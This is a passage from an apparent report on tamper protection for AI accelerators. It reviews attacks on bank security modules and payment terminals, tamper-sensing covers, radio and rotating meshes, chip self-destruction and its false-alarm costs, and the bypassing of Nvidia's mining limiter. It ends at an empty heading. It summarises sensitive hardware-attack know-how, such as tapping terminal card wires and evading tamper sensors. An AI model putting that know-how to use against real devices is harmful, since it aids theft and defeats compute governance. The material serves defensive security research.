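Banks might not have noticed. They kept detailed logs of changes to account balances, but according to Clayton and Bond they audited commands to security modules poorly. A module's output is encrypted, so the people who designed the logs may not have realised that a thief could use it.

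IBM released corrected software within three months. The employee who checks a key could no longer alter it, and the module refused to mix the two types of key. Customers who wanted the new version for other reasons could turn these corrections off. Arnold (2002), replying from IBM on a security mailing list, said nobody had reported a real attack that used the method. IBM could repair modules it had already sold because the fault was in replaceable software, whereas AMD couldn't change the boot ROM in its processors.

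The Level 4 certificate did not protect against this. *Certificate 117* lists only the card and its two lowest layers of start-up software, not the banking program that ran on top of them. A sealed accelerator would also have to accept commands (Caliptra's runtime alone accepts more than 100), and its owner could spend months trying combinations of them.

### Two payment terminals and a paperclip

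A payment terminal needs similar protection at a price a corner shop can afford. In Britain, customers insert a bank card and type a PIN, which the terminal sends to the card's chip for checking. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

Both terminals had serious protection, but neither protected the wire between the card and the processor.

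| | Ingenico i3300 | Dione Xtreme |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | A switch and four contacts detect it | One contact detects it |
| Drilling from behind | A sensing mesh fills a whole layer of the circuit board | No detection |
| Stored keys | Processor in resin, wrapped in a coarse mesh | Processor and keypad in resin together |
| Way to the card's data wire | Openings in a compartment for optional cards | A small hole drilled in the back |
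| Tool | Bent paperclip | Needle |

The wire carried the PIN and the card's details without encryption. These were enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card, which worked in countries without chip cards and in some British cash machines. Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice. The recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds, according to *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the team's questions and answers about the work. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the team repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's PIN without setting off the alarm.

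The Ingenico's mesh stopped an attacker from drilling through the board to reach the wire, but the designers had left openings in the board, some of them for positioning optional sockets. An attacker could tap the wire through these openings, and the compartment's cover hid the tap from customers.

Encrypting the PIN could have made the exposed wire much less important. The card standard allowed this, but British banks had chosen cheaper cards that couldn't do it, saving perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts, by Drimer and colleagues' estimate. Better cards wouldn't have completely solved the problem. In eight of the 15 cards the team examined, the list of PIN-checking methods was unsigned, so an attacker who could alter the traffic could have made the terminal fall back to sending the PIN unencrypted.

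### How the terminals passed their evaluations

Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four criteria: defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a device to steal PINs had to cost that much, take more than ten hours or trigger detection. The team judged that neither terminal met any of them.

The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which government bodies oversee the testing of security products. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the scheme in the UK, did not know of the terminal. It explained that "evaluated" did not mean "certified", and that it supervised only certified products. APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report by a laboratory it refused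 to name.

Drimer and colleagues blame the incentives of everyone involved. The manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory, and could be expected to pick the cheapest and least demanding one. As far as the team could tell, no supervising body had ever withdrawn a laboratory's licence. The merchant bought the terminal from a list approved by the banks, but the cardholder suffered if it failed. Banks often told customers who complained that they must have been careless.

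The engineers may also have lacked the information they needed. The main card standard was 726 pages long, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa. An industry insider told the team that the designers of individual parts had met or exceeded good practice, but nobody had told them how their parts fitted into the security of the whole system.

Drimer and colleagues thought the requirement itself might be impossible for a small, cheap device to meet. A terminal has to accept strangers' cards, so someone could slip a thin circuit into the slot, between the card and the reader, without touching any of the sensors. They hadn't built such a circuit, but they saw no reason it would fail.

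APACS kept both terminals in service, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. Drimer and colleagues knew of two criminal cases then under way in which prosecutors accused the defendants of stealing eight-figure sums.

### Why the 4758's enclosure held

IBM's designers covered the whole module and left no gap, even for a connector. They could do this because everything that handled a secret fitted inside, and keys left the module only in encrypted form. The terminals' designers covered only the processor and parts of the case, and the PIN travelled unencrypted outside the best-protected area. An AI accelerator has many more connections than a bank's module, and Petrie and Aarne want its enclosure to work with both air and liquid cooling. Encrypting the data on the accelerator's cables would reduce what the enclosure has to cover.

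IBM could spend far more on each module than a terminal manufacturer could, which explains some of the difference. But the terminals protected the keys of banks and merchants fairly well and left only the cardholders' data exposed. The manufacturers evidently had the skill and the budget to protect the secrets of the banks, which decided what merchants could buy. Unlike the cardholders, IBM's customers were buying the devices that protected their own keys.

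Manufacturers' payments to evaluators do not fully explain why the terminals failed, since manufacturers also hire the laboratories that test products for FIPS certificates. However, NIST publishes the result, names the laboratory (atsec, for the 4770) and makes a description of the module's security available, so outsiders can at least see who tested what. The 4758 was also less exposed to attack than the terminals, because most potential attackers had to get into a bank first. Its record may therefore exaggerate how well the enclosure would resist an owner with a laboratory.

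An accelerator that enforces a usage policy would have an incentive problem like that of payment terminals. Its buyer would rather not have the policy, and the regulator who relies on the enclosure isn't the manufacturer's customer. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay outsiders $10,000 or $100,000 for each flaw they find, depending on the level of the certificate, so that careless approvals would cost the approver money. Raspberry Pi's contest later supported this idea to some extent, because outsiders competing for a prize found four ways in after two hired firms had tested the chip.

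## Newer ways to sense tampering: covers that hold the key, radio and motion

IBM's battery-powered sheet of conductors has a strong record, but it is a poor fit for an AI server. The keys are lost if the battery runs down in storage, the resin around the electronics traps heat, and the sheet protects only one card. Researchers have built prototypes of three alternatives. The first is a cover that supplies the key itself and needs no battery while the device is off. The second monitors a whole server case with radio waves. The third spins a security mesh around the computer, with gaps that let cooling air through.

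### How a cover produces a key

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit or object with random manufacturing differences that a circuit can measure to produce a key. The device doesn't store the key, so an attacker can't read it from memory when the device is off. In 2019, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues made the cover over a circuit board into a PUF (*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*). The cover uses ordinary flexible circuit boards, whereas their 2018 version needed a custom manufacturing process.

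The cover is 14 centimetres square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. One layer has 16 transmitting electrodes and the next has 16 receiving ones. Each transmitting electrode crosses each receiving one in a separate area, making 256 areas with about 1,800 overlaps each. Every overlap acts as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Etching leaves the edges of the wires slightly uneven, so the capacitance of each area varies randomly from cover to cover.

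The variation is tiny, typically about 30 femtofarads in a total of 50,000. To isolate it, the circuit applies opposite voltages, V and −V, to two neighbouring transmitting electrodes and measures the current at a receiving electrode. If the two capacitances are C and C + D, the current is proportional to

V·C − V·(C + D) = −V·D

The large common part C cancels out, leaving only the difference D. Eight pairs of transmitting electrodes and 16 receiving electrodes give 128 such differences.

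No measurement comes out exactly the same twice, but a key has to be identical every time. The device therefore goes through these steps:

1. In the factory, the circuit measures the 128 differences and sorts each into one of about 40 intervals. The interval numbers are the raw material for the key.
2. The circuit stores how far each measurement lay from the middle of its interval. This offset reveals little about which interval it was.
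3. At each power-on, the circuit measures again and subtracts the stored offsets. Each value then lands near the middle of its interval, where a little noise can't push it into the next one.
4. An error-correcting code repairs the few values that still end up in the wrong interval.
5. The circuit derives the key and uses it to decrypt the firmware or other secrets.

The error-correcting code must correct noise, but if it corrects too much, it will also mask damage from a drill. Immler and colleagues left the choice of code to later work. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) presents a code for this kind of cover, whose key unlocks the device's other keys. In simulation, the code provided 100 bits of security from a cover secret with 306 bits of entropy, or randomness.

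### Tests on 115 covers

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers at a constant temperature. At most about 0.1% of the values landed in the wrong interval. Even with only 16 intervals, two covers typically differed in more than half of their values. Each value contributed about 5.2 bits of randomness, for a total of 665 bits per cover, far more than a key needs. But neighbouring areas are somewhat alike, so an attacker who destroyed one area and learned the values around it would face only about 3.1 bits of uncertainty about the missing value.

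The team also tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C. They widened the intervals to allow for drift, which reduced the randomness to about 4.2 bits per difference. With the wider intervals, usually no more than three to five of the 128 values were wrong, few enough for an error-correcting code to fix. By comparison, IBM specifies its battery-backed 4765 module for operation only between 10 and 35 °C.

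For the drilling tests, the researchers made holes 0.3 millimetres wide, the smallest size certain to cut at least one electrode in each layer, given the spacing of the wires. The check for broken wires would have detected such a hole on its own, so they had to turn it off to study the effect on the key. In two of the attacks, they also reconnected the cut wires.

| Attack | Values changed, out of 128 | Part of the secret destroyed |
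|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 bits |
| One 5 mm hole, wires repaired | 18 | About 62 bits |
| One 0.3 mm hole, wires repaired | 8 | About 28 bits |

Twenty-eight bits amount to some 200 million guesses, which a computer can make quickly. The researchers concede that a repaired cover no longer loses enough of its secret to make guessing infeasible, but the attacker would still have to extract the rest of the measurements through the hole. A separate check, which compares each area's total capacitance with the average, would have detected both repaired holes. An attacker might disable the circuit that performs this check, so it is less robust than the loss of the key, which physical damage to the cover causes directly.

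The large repaired hole was easier to make than it would be in practice, because the team repaired the inner wires before mounting the cover. But they didn't have the tools to try patching one cover with a piece of another. X-ray images showed the wires but revealed nothing useful about the key. In a 2019 conference talk about the paper, Immler and colleagues called the work "only a tiny step" towards sealed devices without batteries, and named repairs as a particular weakness of off-the-shelf materials.

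### The gap after start-up

A cover that only supplies a key at start-up protects a device while it is off. Once the device is running, its decrypted keys and data sit in memory, and drilling through the cover spoils only the next start-up. This is a serious gap for an accelerator that runs for months between restarts. Deriving the key again at intervals might be too slow to close the gap, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that it could take seconds, compared with milliseconds for active sensing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using the cover first as the source of the key and then as a sensor.

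After start-up, the circuit in Immler's cover alternates between checking for cut or bridged wires and measuring the capacitances again. It raises an alarm if a capacitance difference moves too far from its start-up value or jumps between two measurements, or if a total capacitance differs from the average by more than 15%. The start-up measurement takes 384 milliseconds because the circuit averages ten readings. A single pass during operation takes about 38 milliseconds, and the wire check is faster.

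The device then has to erase its secrets before the attacker can read them or interfere. *NonSense* (2026), a study of tamper sensors in programmable chips, describes response circuits that wait for the next clock tick before they clear the data. This delay is normally tiny, but the erasure depends on the clock still running. An attacker might also cut the power first, so the device needs enough stored energy to finish erasing, as Immler and colleagues note. A cover without a battery therefore still needs a small power reserve inside.

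Petrie and Aarne point out that the cover could enforce a usage policy only if its key also decrypted something the accelerator can't operate without.

### Radio waves inside a server case

A cover of fine wires becomes harder to make and mount as the protected area grows. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) instead uses the space inside a metal server case as the sensor. One antenna sends a signal and another receives it after it bounces off the walls and components. The pattern of reflections depends on the position of everything inside, so inserting a needle, opening the lid or adding a chip changes it.

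The system measures the strength of the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares it with a reference from a trusted setting. If a is the strength at one frequency now and b the strength in the reference, the difference is

(a − b)² / (a² + b²)

The result is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 if the strengths are very different. Dividing by a² + b² gives weak frequencies as much influence as strong ones. The system averages the result over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

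A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid of an empty aluminium box. The radio system reliably detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres deep. It barely responded to the first 10 millimetres, because the radio field is weak near the walls.

The same group then spent ten days testing a working Dell server. Its processors alternated between idle and full load about every three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20 °C. Heat and fans also altered the reflections, so the researchers first recorded 300 ordinary readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. They pushed thicker needles, 1 millimetre across, 40 millimetres in.

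With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. However, the team did not test another 53 holes that gave access to the inside of the server, nearly a third of the reachable positions. These included most of the positions that the antennas covered poorly. More antennas might cover the untested positions, but the underside of the main circuit board would probably stay exposed without a redesign.

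The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of reliability, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it. They tested one server for ten days, which is too short to rule out one false alarm per server per year, and even that rate would be too high for a large data centre.

Staat and colleagues tested only metal needles, in holes they had drilled beforehand. Drilling into a running server would probably disturb the signal and make the attack easier to detect. A plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. The radio needs a battery during shipping and power cuts, since the system must treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion. But the owner can open the case for repairs and record a new reference afterwards, which is impossible with IBM's resin-filled module.

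### Fans, bandwidth and forged signals

The original system used a 7-gigahertz-wide range of frequencies, which could interfere with other radio services and break the rules on who may transmit on which frequencies. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tried to use a much narrower range. They put a programmable reflector into a desktop computer. The reflector is a circuit board with 64 small elements that each reflect radio waves in one of two ways, and changing their settings changes the whole pattern of reflections.

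The researchers inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres at 250 positions. Using the full 7 gigahertz, the system detected it at every position. Using a band of only 20 megahertz, the width of a narrow Wi-Fi channel, it missed the needle at about three-quarters of the positions at one frequency. Some reflector settings improved detection considerably. Making the received signal as weak as possible worked best, because the signal is weak when many reflections cancel one another, and even a thin needle upsets that balance.

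The reflector was even more useful against the effects of a fan. These are the results for the 20-megahertz band:

| Conditions | Readings that gave a false alarm | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random reflector settings, fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random settings, fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings, fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned settings, fan on, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
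| Tuned settings, fan on, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Without tuning, an operator would have to choose between constant alarms and missing most needles. Even a 2.4% false-alarm rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day at one reading a second, so the operator would also have to reset the threshold. With the threshold reset, the system still missed almost a quarter of the needles. An attacker can't easily tell in advance which needle positions will go undetected, but could find out by testing several identical machines.

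Such an attacker could also study how a needle changes the signal and transmit a second signal that hides the change. The 2021 paper had assumed that the reflections were too complex for this. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues dropped that assumption and calculated what a well-informed attacker could achieve. Their defence keeps the reflector's settings secret, so the attacker doesn't know which signal to send. At the best frequencies, the attacker then hid fewer than 10% of the needles. However, the defence uses random settings, while the remedy for the fan uses tuned ones. The researchers suggest preparing many tuned settings and choosing among them at random, but they haven't tested this.

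### A mesh that spins

A fine mesh is hard to make because its wires have to be closer together than the width of a drill. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) proposes a coarse mesh, made from ordinary circuit boards, that rotates around the computer at about 1,000 turns a minute. The computer stays still, and its power and data cables enter through a hollow shaft. To bridge the mesh's wires, an attacker would have to stop the mesh or work on it while it moves.

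A sensor on the mesh detects any attempt to stop it by measuring the outward acceleration, a, which depends on the radius r and the speed of rotation ω:

a = ω²·r

At 1,000 turns a minute, a point on the mesh 10 centimetres from the axis has an acceleration more than 100 times that of gravity. Halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter, a change that any commercial sensor can detect. The acceleration also prevents a person from rotating with the mesh to work on it. A robot could, but it would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 50 parts per million to stay over the same 5-millimetre spot for ten seconds.

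The greatest advantage for AI chips is cooling. The mesh has to pass over each part of the computer only once per turn, so it can have long gaps through which air flows. The heat a chip can get rid of is the permitted temperature difference divided by the thermal resistance, which measures how strongly the material in between holds heat back. For a difference of 60 °C, Götte and Scheuermann compare a typical resin layer, at 2 °C per watt, with a good processor cooler, at 0.1 °C per watt:

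60 / 2 = 30 watts, against 60 / 0.1 = 600 watts

No accelerator for large AI models could work within 30 watts. The 600-watt figure for a CPU cooler is theoretical, and liquid cooling would be harder because the pipes would also have to pass through the shaft.

The shaft is the weakest spot, because the mesh moves slowly there and the opening for the cables might let a probe in. The designers suggest adding a second rotating disc inside, though this means another moving part. Contactless attacks, such as measuring the computer's radiation, remain possible.

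Their prototype could hold one or two Raspberry Pi computers and ran at over 1,000 turns a minute, although they had to clamp it to the workbench because it vibrated. Above 300 turns a minute, the acceleration readings matched the theory to within 0.5%. They ran these tests without the vertical strips of the mesh. Nobody attacked the device, so its resistance to intruders has been argued for but not tested.

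The claim that it would rarely give false alarms does too. Götte and Scheuermann point out that the ground acceleration in Japan's 2011 earthquake reached only about 0.3 times gravity, far too little to resemble an attempt to stop the mesh. They have no data from years of operation, when bearings would wear out. Technicians could stop the mesh to replace a bearing if they had a digital permit from the operator. If the mesh were used to enforce a usage policy, a regulator would have to issue the permit, because otherwise the owner could stop the mesh at any time.

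A rotating mesh is also an awkward shape for a data centre. The Dell server in the radio experiment is 45 centimetres wide and 9 centimetres high. A mesh rotating around the server's long axis would need a diameter of at least 46 centimetres, so each server would take up the height of about five servers.

### How the three designs compare

| | PUF cover | Anti-tamper radio | Spinning mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
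| Power while the computer is off | None | Continuous, from a battery | Continuous; about 10 watts for the motor, by estimate |
| Time per check | 384 ms at start-up; about 38 ms per pass when running | 250 to 700 ms per reading; the prototype averages ten | Prototype read its speed every 100 ms |
| Smallest intrusion detected | 0.3 mm hole | 0.1 mm needle in an empty box; 1 mm needle in a running server | Not tested |
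| False alarms | Few wrong values between −20 and +60 °C; no long test of a complete device | None in ten days, with a threshold chosen to avoid them | Not measured |
| Strong cooling | Difficult; heat has to pass through the cover | Ordinary fans work but disturb the signal | Air flows through the gaps |

The cover is the only one of the three methods that can protect an unpowered chip in a crate. A large laptop battery would run the spinning mesh for an estimated ten hours, so a two-day delivery would need five to ten batteries. The mesh would have to stay plugged in during months of storage in a warehouse.

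Radio sensing is slow to react. If it averages ten readings, a decision takes about 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 7 seconds with the cheap chips. Its designers expect to speed this up, but an attacker who has already prepared an opening could do a lot in seven seconds. The delay matters less if the aim is only to stop the owner from using an altered accelerator, because the device can still disable itself a few seconds later unless the attacker has reached the circuit that does so.

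Combining the cover and the radio could make sense for an AI server. A small cover over the security processor would hold the key and protect it during shipping, and the radio would monitor the rest of the case during operation. The accelerators could then keep their normal cooling. But the radio would have to work reliably despite a modern server's powerful fans or coolant pumps, and the published tests used an older server and a desktop computer.

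No outsiders have yet attacked any of the three designs in a public test. Staat and colleagues propose building a complete system, defining exactly what counts as a break, and having a third party with full knowledge of the design try to break it.

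## Destroying the chip when tampering is detected

Covers, radio and motion sensors only detect tampering, so how much the attacker gains depends on how the device responds. Erasing the keys is enough if the attacker wants the keys themselves, as with a bank's security module. When the aim is to protect confidential data, Petrie and Aarne say that someone also has to find out about the tampering, because otherwise the owner may go back to using a compromised accelerator. They suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that staff investigate whenever a signal stops.

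To enforce a usage policy by erasure, a designer must encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware or tuned settings, with a key that the chip erases when it detects tampering. But an attacker who obtains one readable copy of the firmware can use it to revive every erased chip of that model, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Settings tuned separately for each chip are harder to leak in bulk, although someone who knows the tuning procedure could work them out again. Permanently disabling the hardware is the only reliable response to a capable attacker.

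Erasure also leaves the circuit intact, so an attacker can still extract the chip's design, as *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) warns.

### Ways to disable a chip

Overvoltage is the easiest method to add to an existing accelerator. Capacitors store charge during normal operation, and an alarm releases it into circuits that can't withstand the voltage. Tada, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) built a version inside the chip. When a built-in sensor detects tampering, a coil in the wiring above a cryptographic processor produces an impulse of more than 10 volts. The coil takes up no extra chip area and needs no special manufacturing steps. The prototype worked, but the team made it with a 180-nanometre process, many generations older than those used for AI chips. An accelerator also has many identical cores, so a surge that destroyed some of them might leave the rest usable.

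Antifuses can spread the damage more evenly. Petrie and Aarne propose embedding thousands or millions of them throughout the die and designing the accelerator to work only with a particular pattern. An alarm would permanently burn many of them at once. They consider this highly effective, but a manufacturer has to design it in from the start.

The accelerator's circuits would also have to depend on the antifuses in many separate places. If the chip read a million antifuses at start-up and then set a single "enabled" signal, an attacker would only need to force that signal, much as Plin did on the RP2350.

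A reactive film destroys the die with heat. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* describes an add-on module that destroyed a silicon chip in less than 10 milliseconds and requires no special chip design. That is much faster than some forms of detection, such as the anti-tamper radio, which took several seconds to determine whether tampering had occurred. On an accelerator, however, the film might lie between the die and its cooler, where the chip's heat would pass through it, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

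O'Gara and colleagues also list acid, as well as materials that expand when heated and shatter the chip. Another approach, which the American military funded for several years, is to mount the chip on something that breaks.

### DARPA's vanishing electronics

In January 2013, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme called Vanishing Programmable Resources. Troops were leaving cheap radios and sensors scattered across battlefields, where an enemy could collect and study them. According to DARPA's *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013), the agency wanted electronics that worked as well as ordinary ones but broke down on command or when conditions such as temperature changed. Earlier devices of this kind had to be submerged in water to break down. The programme was to end with a demonstration of a sensor that could communicate with a remote user.

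Fortune (2015) put the budget at about $18 million. Honeywell received $2.5 million in December 2013 to develop components that decompose (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Honeywell to investigate transient electronic components able to decompose on demand*, 2013). BAE Systems received a $4.5 million contract the following month (Brewin, *Pentagon Wants to Develop Electronics That Can Vaporize*, 2014). IBM won $3,455,473 on 31 January 2014, and the award notice describes a plan to attach chips to strained glass that would reduce them to powder as it shattered (SAM Daily, 2014).

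The best-documented result came from PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, which also used glass. Its lead researcher, Gregory Whiting, explained the method in Live Science's *This Computer Chip Will Self-Destruct in 5 Seconds*. The team placed thin, sodium-rich glass in a hot potassium bath, where potassium ions replaced smaller sodium ions and put the glass under great stress. Tempering with heat alone works only on glass at least a millimetre thick, which is too thick to break into tiny fragments. PARC's glass was a quarter of a millimetre thick. The team could attach a finished silicon chip to the glass or make the circuit and the glass together.

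PARC showed the device in September 2015 at a DARPA forum in St. Louis. Visitors pointed a laser at a light sensor, which switched on a small heater. The heat started a crack, which stress in the glass spread through the whole sheet, shattering the chip as well. PARC's *DARPA-Funded Vanishing Electronics Offers Commercial Promise in Personal Data Protection* reports several dozen live demonstrations, in which the device disintegrated within a couple of seconds. PARC then extended its contract with DARPA.

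Whiting argued that shattering a chip protects data better than wiping or smashing it, because those methods can leave recoverable bits in their original order. This is useful if a military sensor is captured, but an accelerator subject to a usage policy only needs to stop computing, so shattering it adds little. Glass also conducts heat poorly, which hardly matters in a small sensor but would make an accelerator harder to cool.

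These prototypes show that a chip can destroy itself on command, but not that it can do so while an attacker is trying to prevent it, for example by draining the stored charge or cutting the wire from the sensor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that there is still little evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

### Explosives on a GPU

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the summary of a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, describes eight tests of small commercial explosive charges on Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre GPU. The explosion destroyed the die in four tests. In the others, it knocked the chip loose, left it intact or had no clear effect.

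The speaker argued that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasure and called the method suitable for immediate use. The results don't support that yet, because the team tried each arrangement only once, and even the successful ones might often fail. The team left combining the charge with advanced tamper sensors for future work.

The legal obstacles are considerable. The team needed federal, state and local permits and worked under licensed specialists. An operator might need trained staff, permits to store and handle the charges, approval for transport and a procedure for disposing of old cards. The rules also differ between countries, which makes it harder to sell the product worldwide. The speaker hopes to develop a sealed unit that contains the blast and needs no licence to ship or handle, but nobody has certified one.

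Self-destruction could also endanger whoever opens the device, who may be a technician or a customs officer rather than a thief. Amit Lal, who developed another self-destructing chip, said in Popular Science's *These self-destructing electronics can turn your data to dust on command*, "I wouldn't say you should hold this while it's self-destructing." He suggested that sensors could prevent the destruction when a person is nearby. This would protect a technician, but it would also keep the chip intact for an attacker, who has to be nearby to open it.

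Overvoltage and antifuses avoid most of these problems because the damage stays inside the chip. A usage policy requires only that the accelerator stop working permanently, so explosives would be hard to justify even if they were reliable.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose that an operator has 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and that each one has a false trigger once in 1,000 years on average. If every trigger destroys the accelerator, the yearly loss is

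100,000 × (1 / 1,000) × $30,000 = $3 million

That is 100 accelerators a year, or 0.1% of a fleet worth $3 billion. Over five years the loss reaches about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2% in typical circumstances, or 5% if regulations require the protection. By that standard the loss is tolerable, and it would take twice as many false triggers to bring it to about 1%.

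The interruptions from false triggers would be tolerable too. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,000 GPUs and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At the assumed rate, false triggers would have added two or three interruptions.

Achieving such a low rate is harder. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one false trigger per accelerator in 1,000 years, a manufacturer would have to run about 3,000 accelerators for a year without a single false trigger. Adding sensors raises the rate. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors, each able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't stop it by disabling one part. If each accelerator had ten such sensors, and each sensor gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 1,000 of them a year, worth $30 million.

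The calculation also assumes that false triggers are spread out over time. A power surge or a bad batch of sensors could destroy thousands of accelerators in one day, even if the average rate over many years were low.

Now suppose that the response only erases keys, and the manufacturer can reload them after inspecting the accelerator. Assume that transport and inspection cost $1,000 and take two weeks. If an accelerator loses its value evenly over five years, two weeks out of service cost about $230, so each false trigger costs about $1,230.

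| False triggers per accelerator | Triggers per year in the fleet | Yearly loss if the chip is destroyed | Yearly loss if the manufacturer restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 10,000 | $300 million | $12.3 million |
| One in 100 years | 1,000 | $30 million | $1.23 million |
| One in 1,000 years | 100 | $3 million | $123,000 |

Reversible erasure cuts the loss by about 96%, which could let the manufacturer use much more sensitive detectors. But it also makes failed attacks cheaper. In the earlier example of a class break, half of all attempts destroyed the chip, so each success cost $30,200, more than the $10,000 the attacker gained. If the attacker could get the erased chips restored, each success would cost about $1,430 and the attack would be profitable again.

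The manufacturer would therefore have to distinguish accidents from attacks, which IBM's designers considered basically unsolvable for their own module. Careful inspection would help, but it probably wouldn't catch every skilled attacker. The facility that reloads the keys would also become a target, because anyone who stole its tools could revive erased chips.

A compromise would be to erase the keys at the first alarm and burn the antifuses only if a different kind of sensor confirmed it. This would save many accelerators from accidental destruction, but an attacker who could fool the second sensor would risk only the erasure of the keys, which is reversible.

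### Keeping the trigger off the network

Anyone who can trigger a destructive response can use it against the accelerator's owner. PARC designed its glass chip for remote destruction, and Whiting suggested that the signal could arrive by radio or Wi-Fi. Remote destruction makes sense on a battlefield, where the owner wants to destroy a captured device. But in a data centre, an attacker who learned the signal might be able to destroy the whole $3 billion fleet.

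The attacker could also be a government that helped design or manufacture the protection. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might hide a back door that disables accelerators on a signal or at a set time. A subtler back door could introduce unpredictable errors that slow a rival's AI development. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

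*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the sensors and the tamper response separate from the processor that checks usage policies and receives updates, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. That processor can still stop the accelerator without damaging it if the owner breaks a rule. A hacker who took over the updates might be able to halt every accelerator, but owners could use them again once the manufacturer had fixed the problem.

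Because of this separation, the manufacturer can't correct overly sensitive sensors with an update over the network, since an attacker could use the same route to trigger them. The alarm thresholds have to be right when the accelerators leave the factory, or technicians will have to adjust each accelerator individually, using a procedure that an attacker can't imitate.

The separation also doesn't stop sabotage by someone inside the building, who only has to trigger a sensor rather than defeat it. An employee can already destroy accelerators one at a time with a hammer, but a radio transmitter might trigger the anti-tamper radios in a whole row of servers at once.

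## Restrictions that the owner wants removed: Nvidia's mining limit and the Xbox One

Graphics cards and game consoles rely on secure boot and signed software rather than self-destruction, because their makers sell them to the public by the million and would have to replace every one destroyed by a false alarm. Some customers badly want to remove the restrictions this software enforces. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and within 15 months miners had restored full speed on most of them. Microsoft's Xbox One console, which ran only approved games, went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until 2026.

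### A speed limit for miners

In early 2021, Ethereum paid people whose computers won a guessing contest in which each guess required calculating a hash. GPUs are good at this, so miners bought gaming cards in bulk and gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia tried to deter miners by roughly halving the mining speed of the RTX 3060, launched that February, without slowing down games.

The limit was a usage policy that depended on recognising the forbidden use. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, the driver slowed the card when it detected specific attributes of Ethereum mining. Nvidia applied the limit only to new products, so owners of older cards could install new drivers without losing performance.

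Because the driver runs on the owner's computer, people asked why miners couldn't modify it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports Nvidia's answer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented this, but Nvidia didn't publish the details. Such a handshake would normally prevent the card from running at full speed unless the driver carried Nvidia's approval.

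| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with the limit | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver that lifts the limit | 100% in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia ships cards with a revised limit | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining software partly bypasses the revised limit | 70% |
| February 2022 | Thieves steal Nvidia data and demand an end to the limit | No change |
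| May 2022 | Mining software fully bypasses the revised limit | 100% on most models |
| Weeks later | Mining software partly bypasses a third version, on two newer models | About 90% |
| September 2022 | Ethereum abolishes mining | None |

### The driver that Nvidia released by mistake

The limit held for less than a month before Nvidia published a test driver for developers that removed it. The company told HotHardware that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites had already copied it.

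The driver was genuine, so nobody had to defeat the handshake. A valid signature proves that the company released a piece of software, but not that it intended to. Engineers often need unrestricted versions for their own tests, and if one gets out, it can do as much damage as a successful attack.

Nvidia responded with a new version of the limit, which AnandTech describes in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Cards shipped from mid-May 2021 had the new version and wouldn't work with the faulty driver. Cards already sold still worked with that driver, and their owners only had to keep a copy of it. This is the weakness of rollback protection described earlier.

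### How mining software escaped detection

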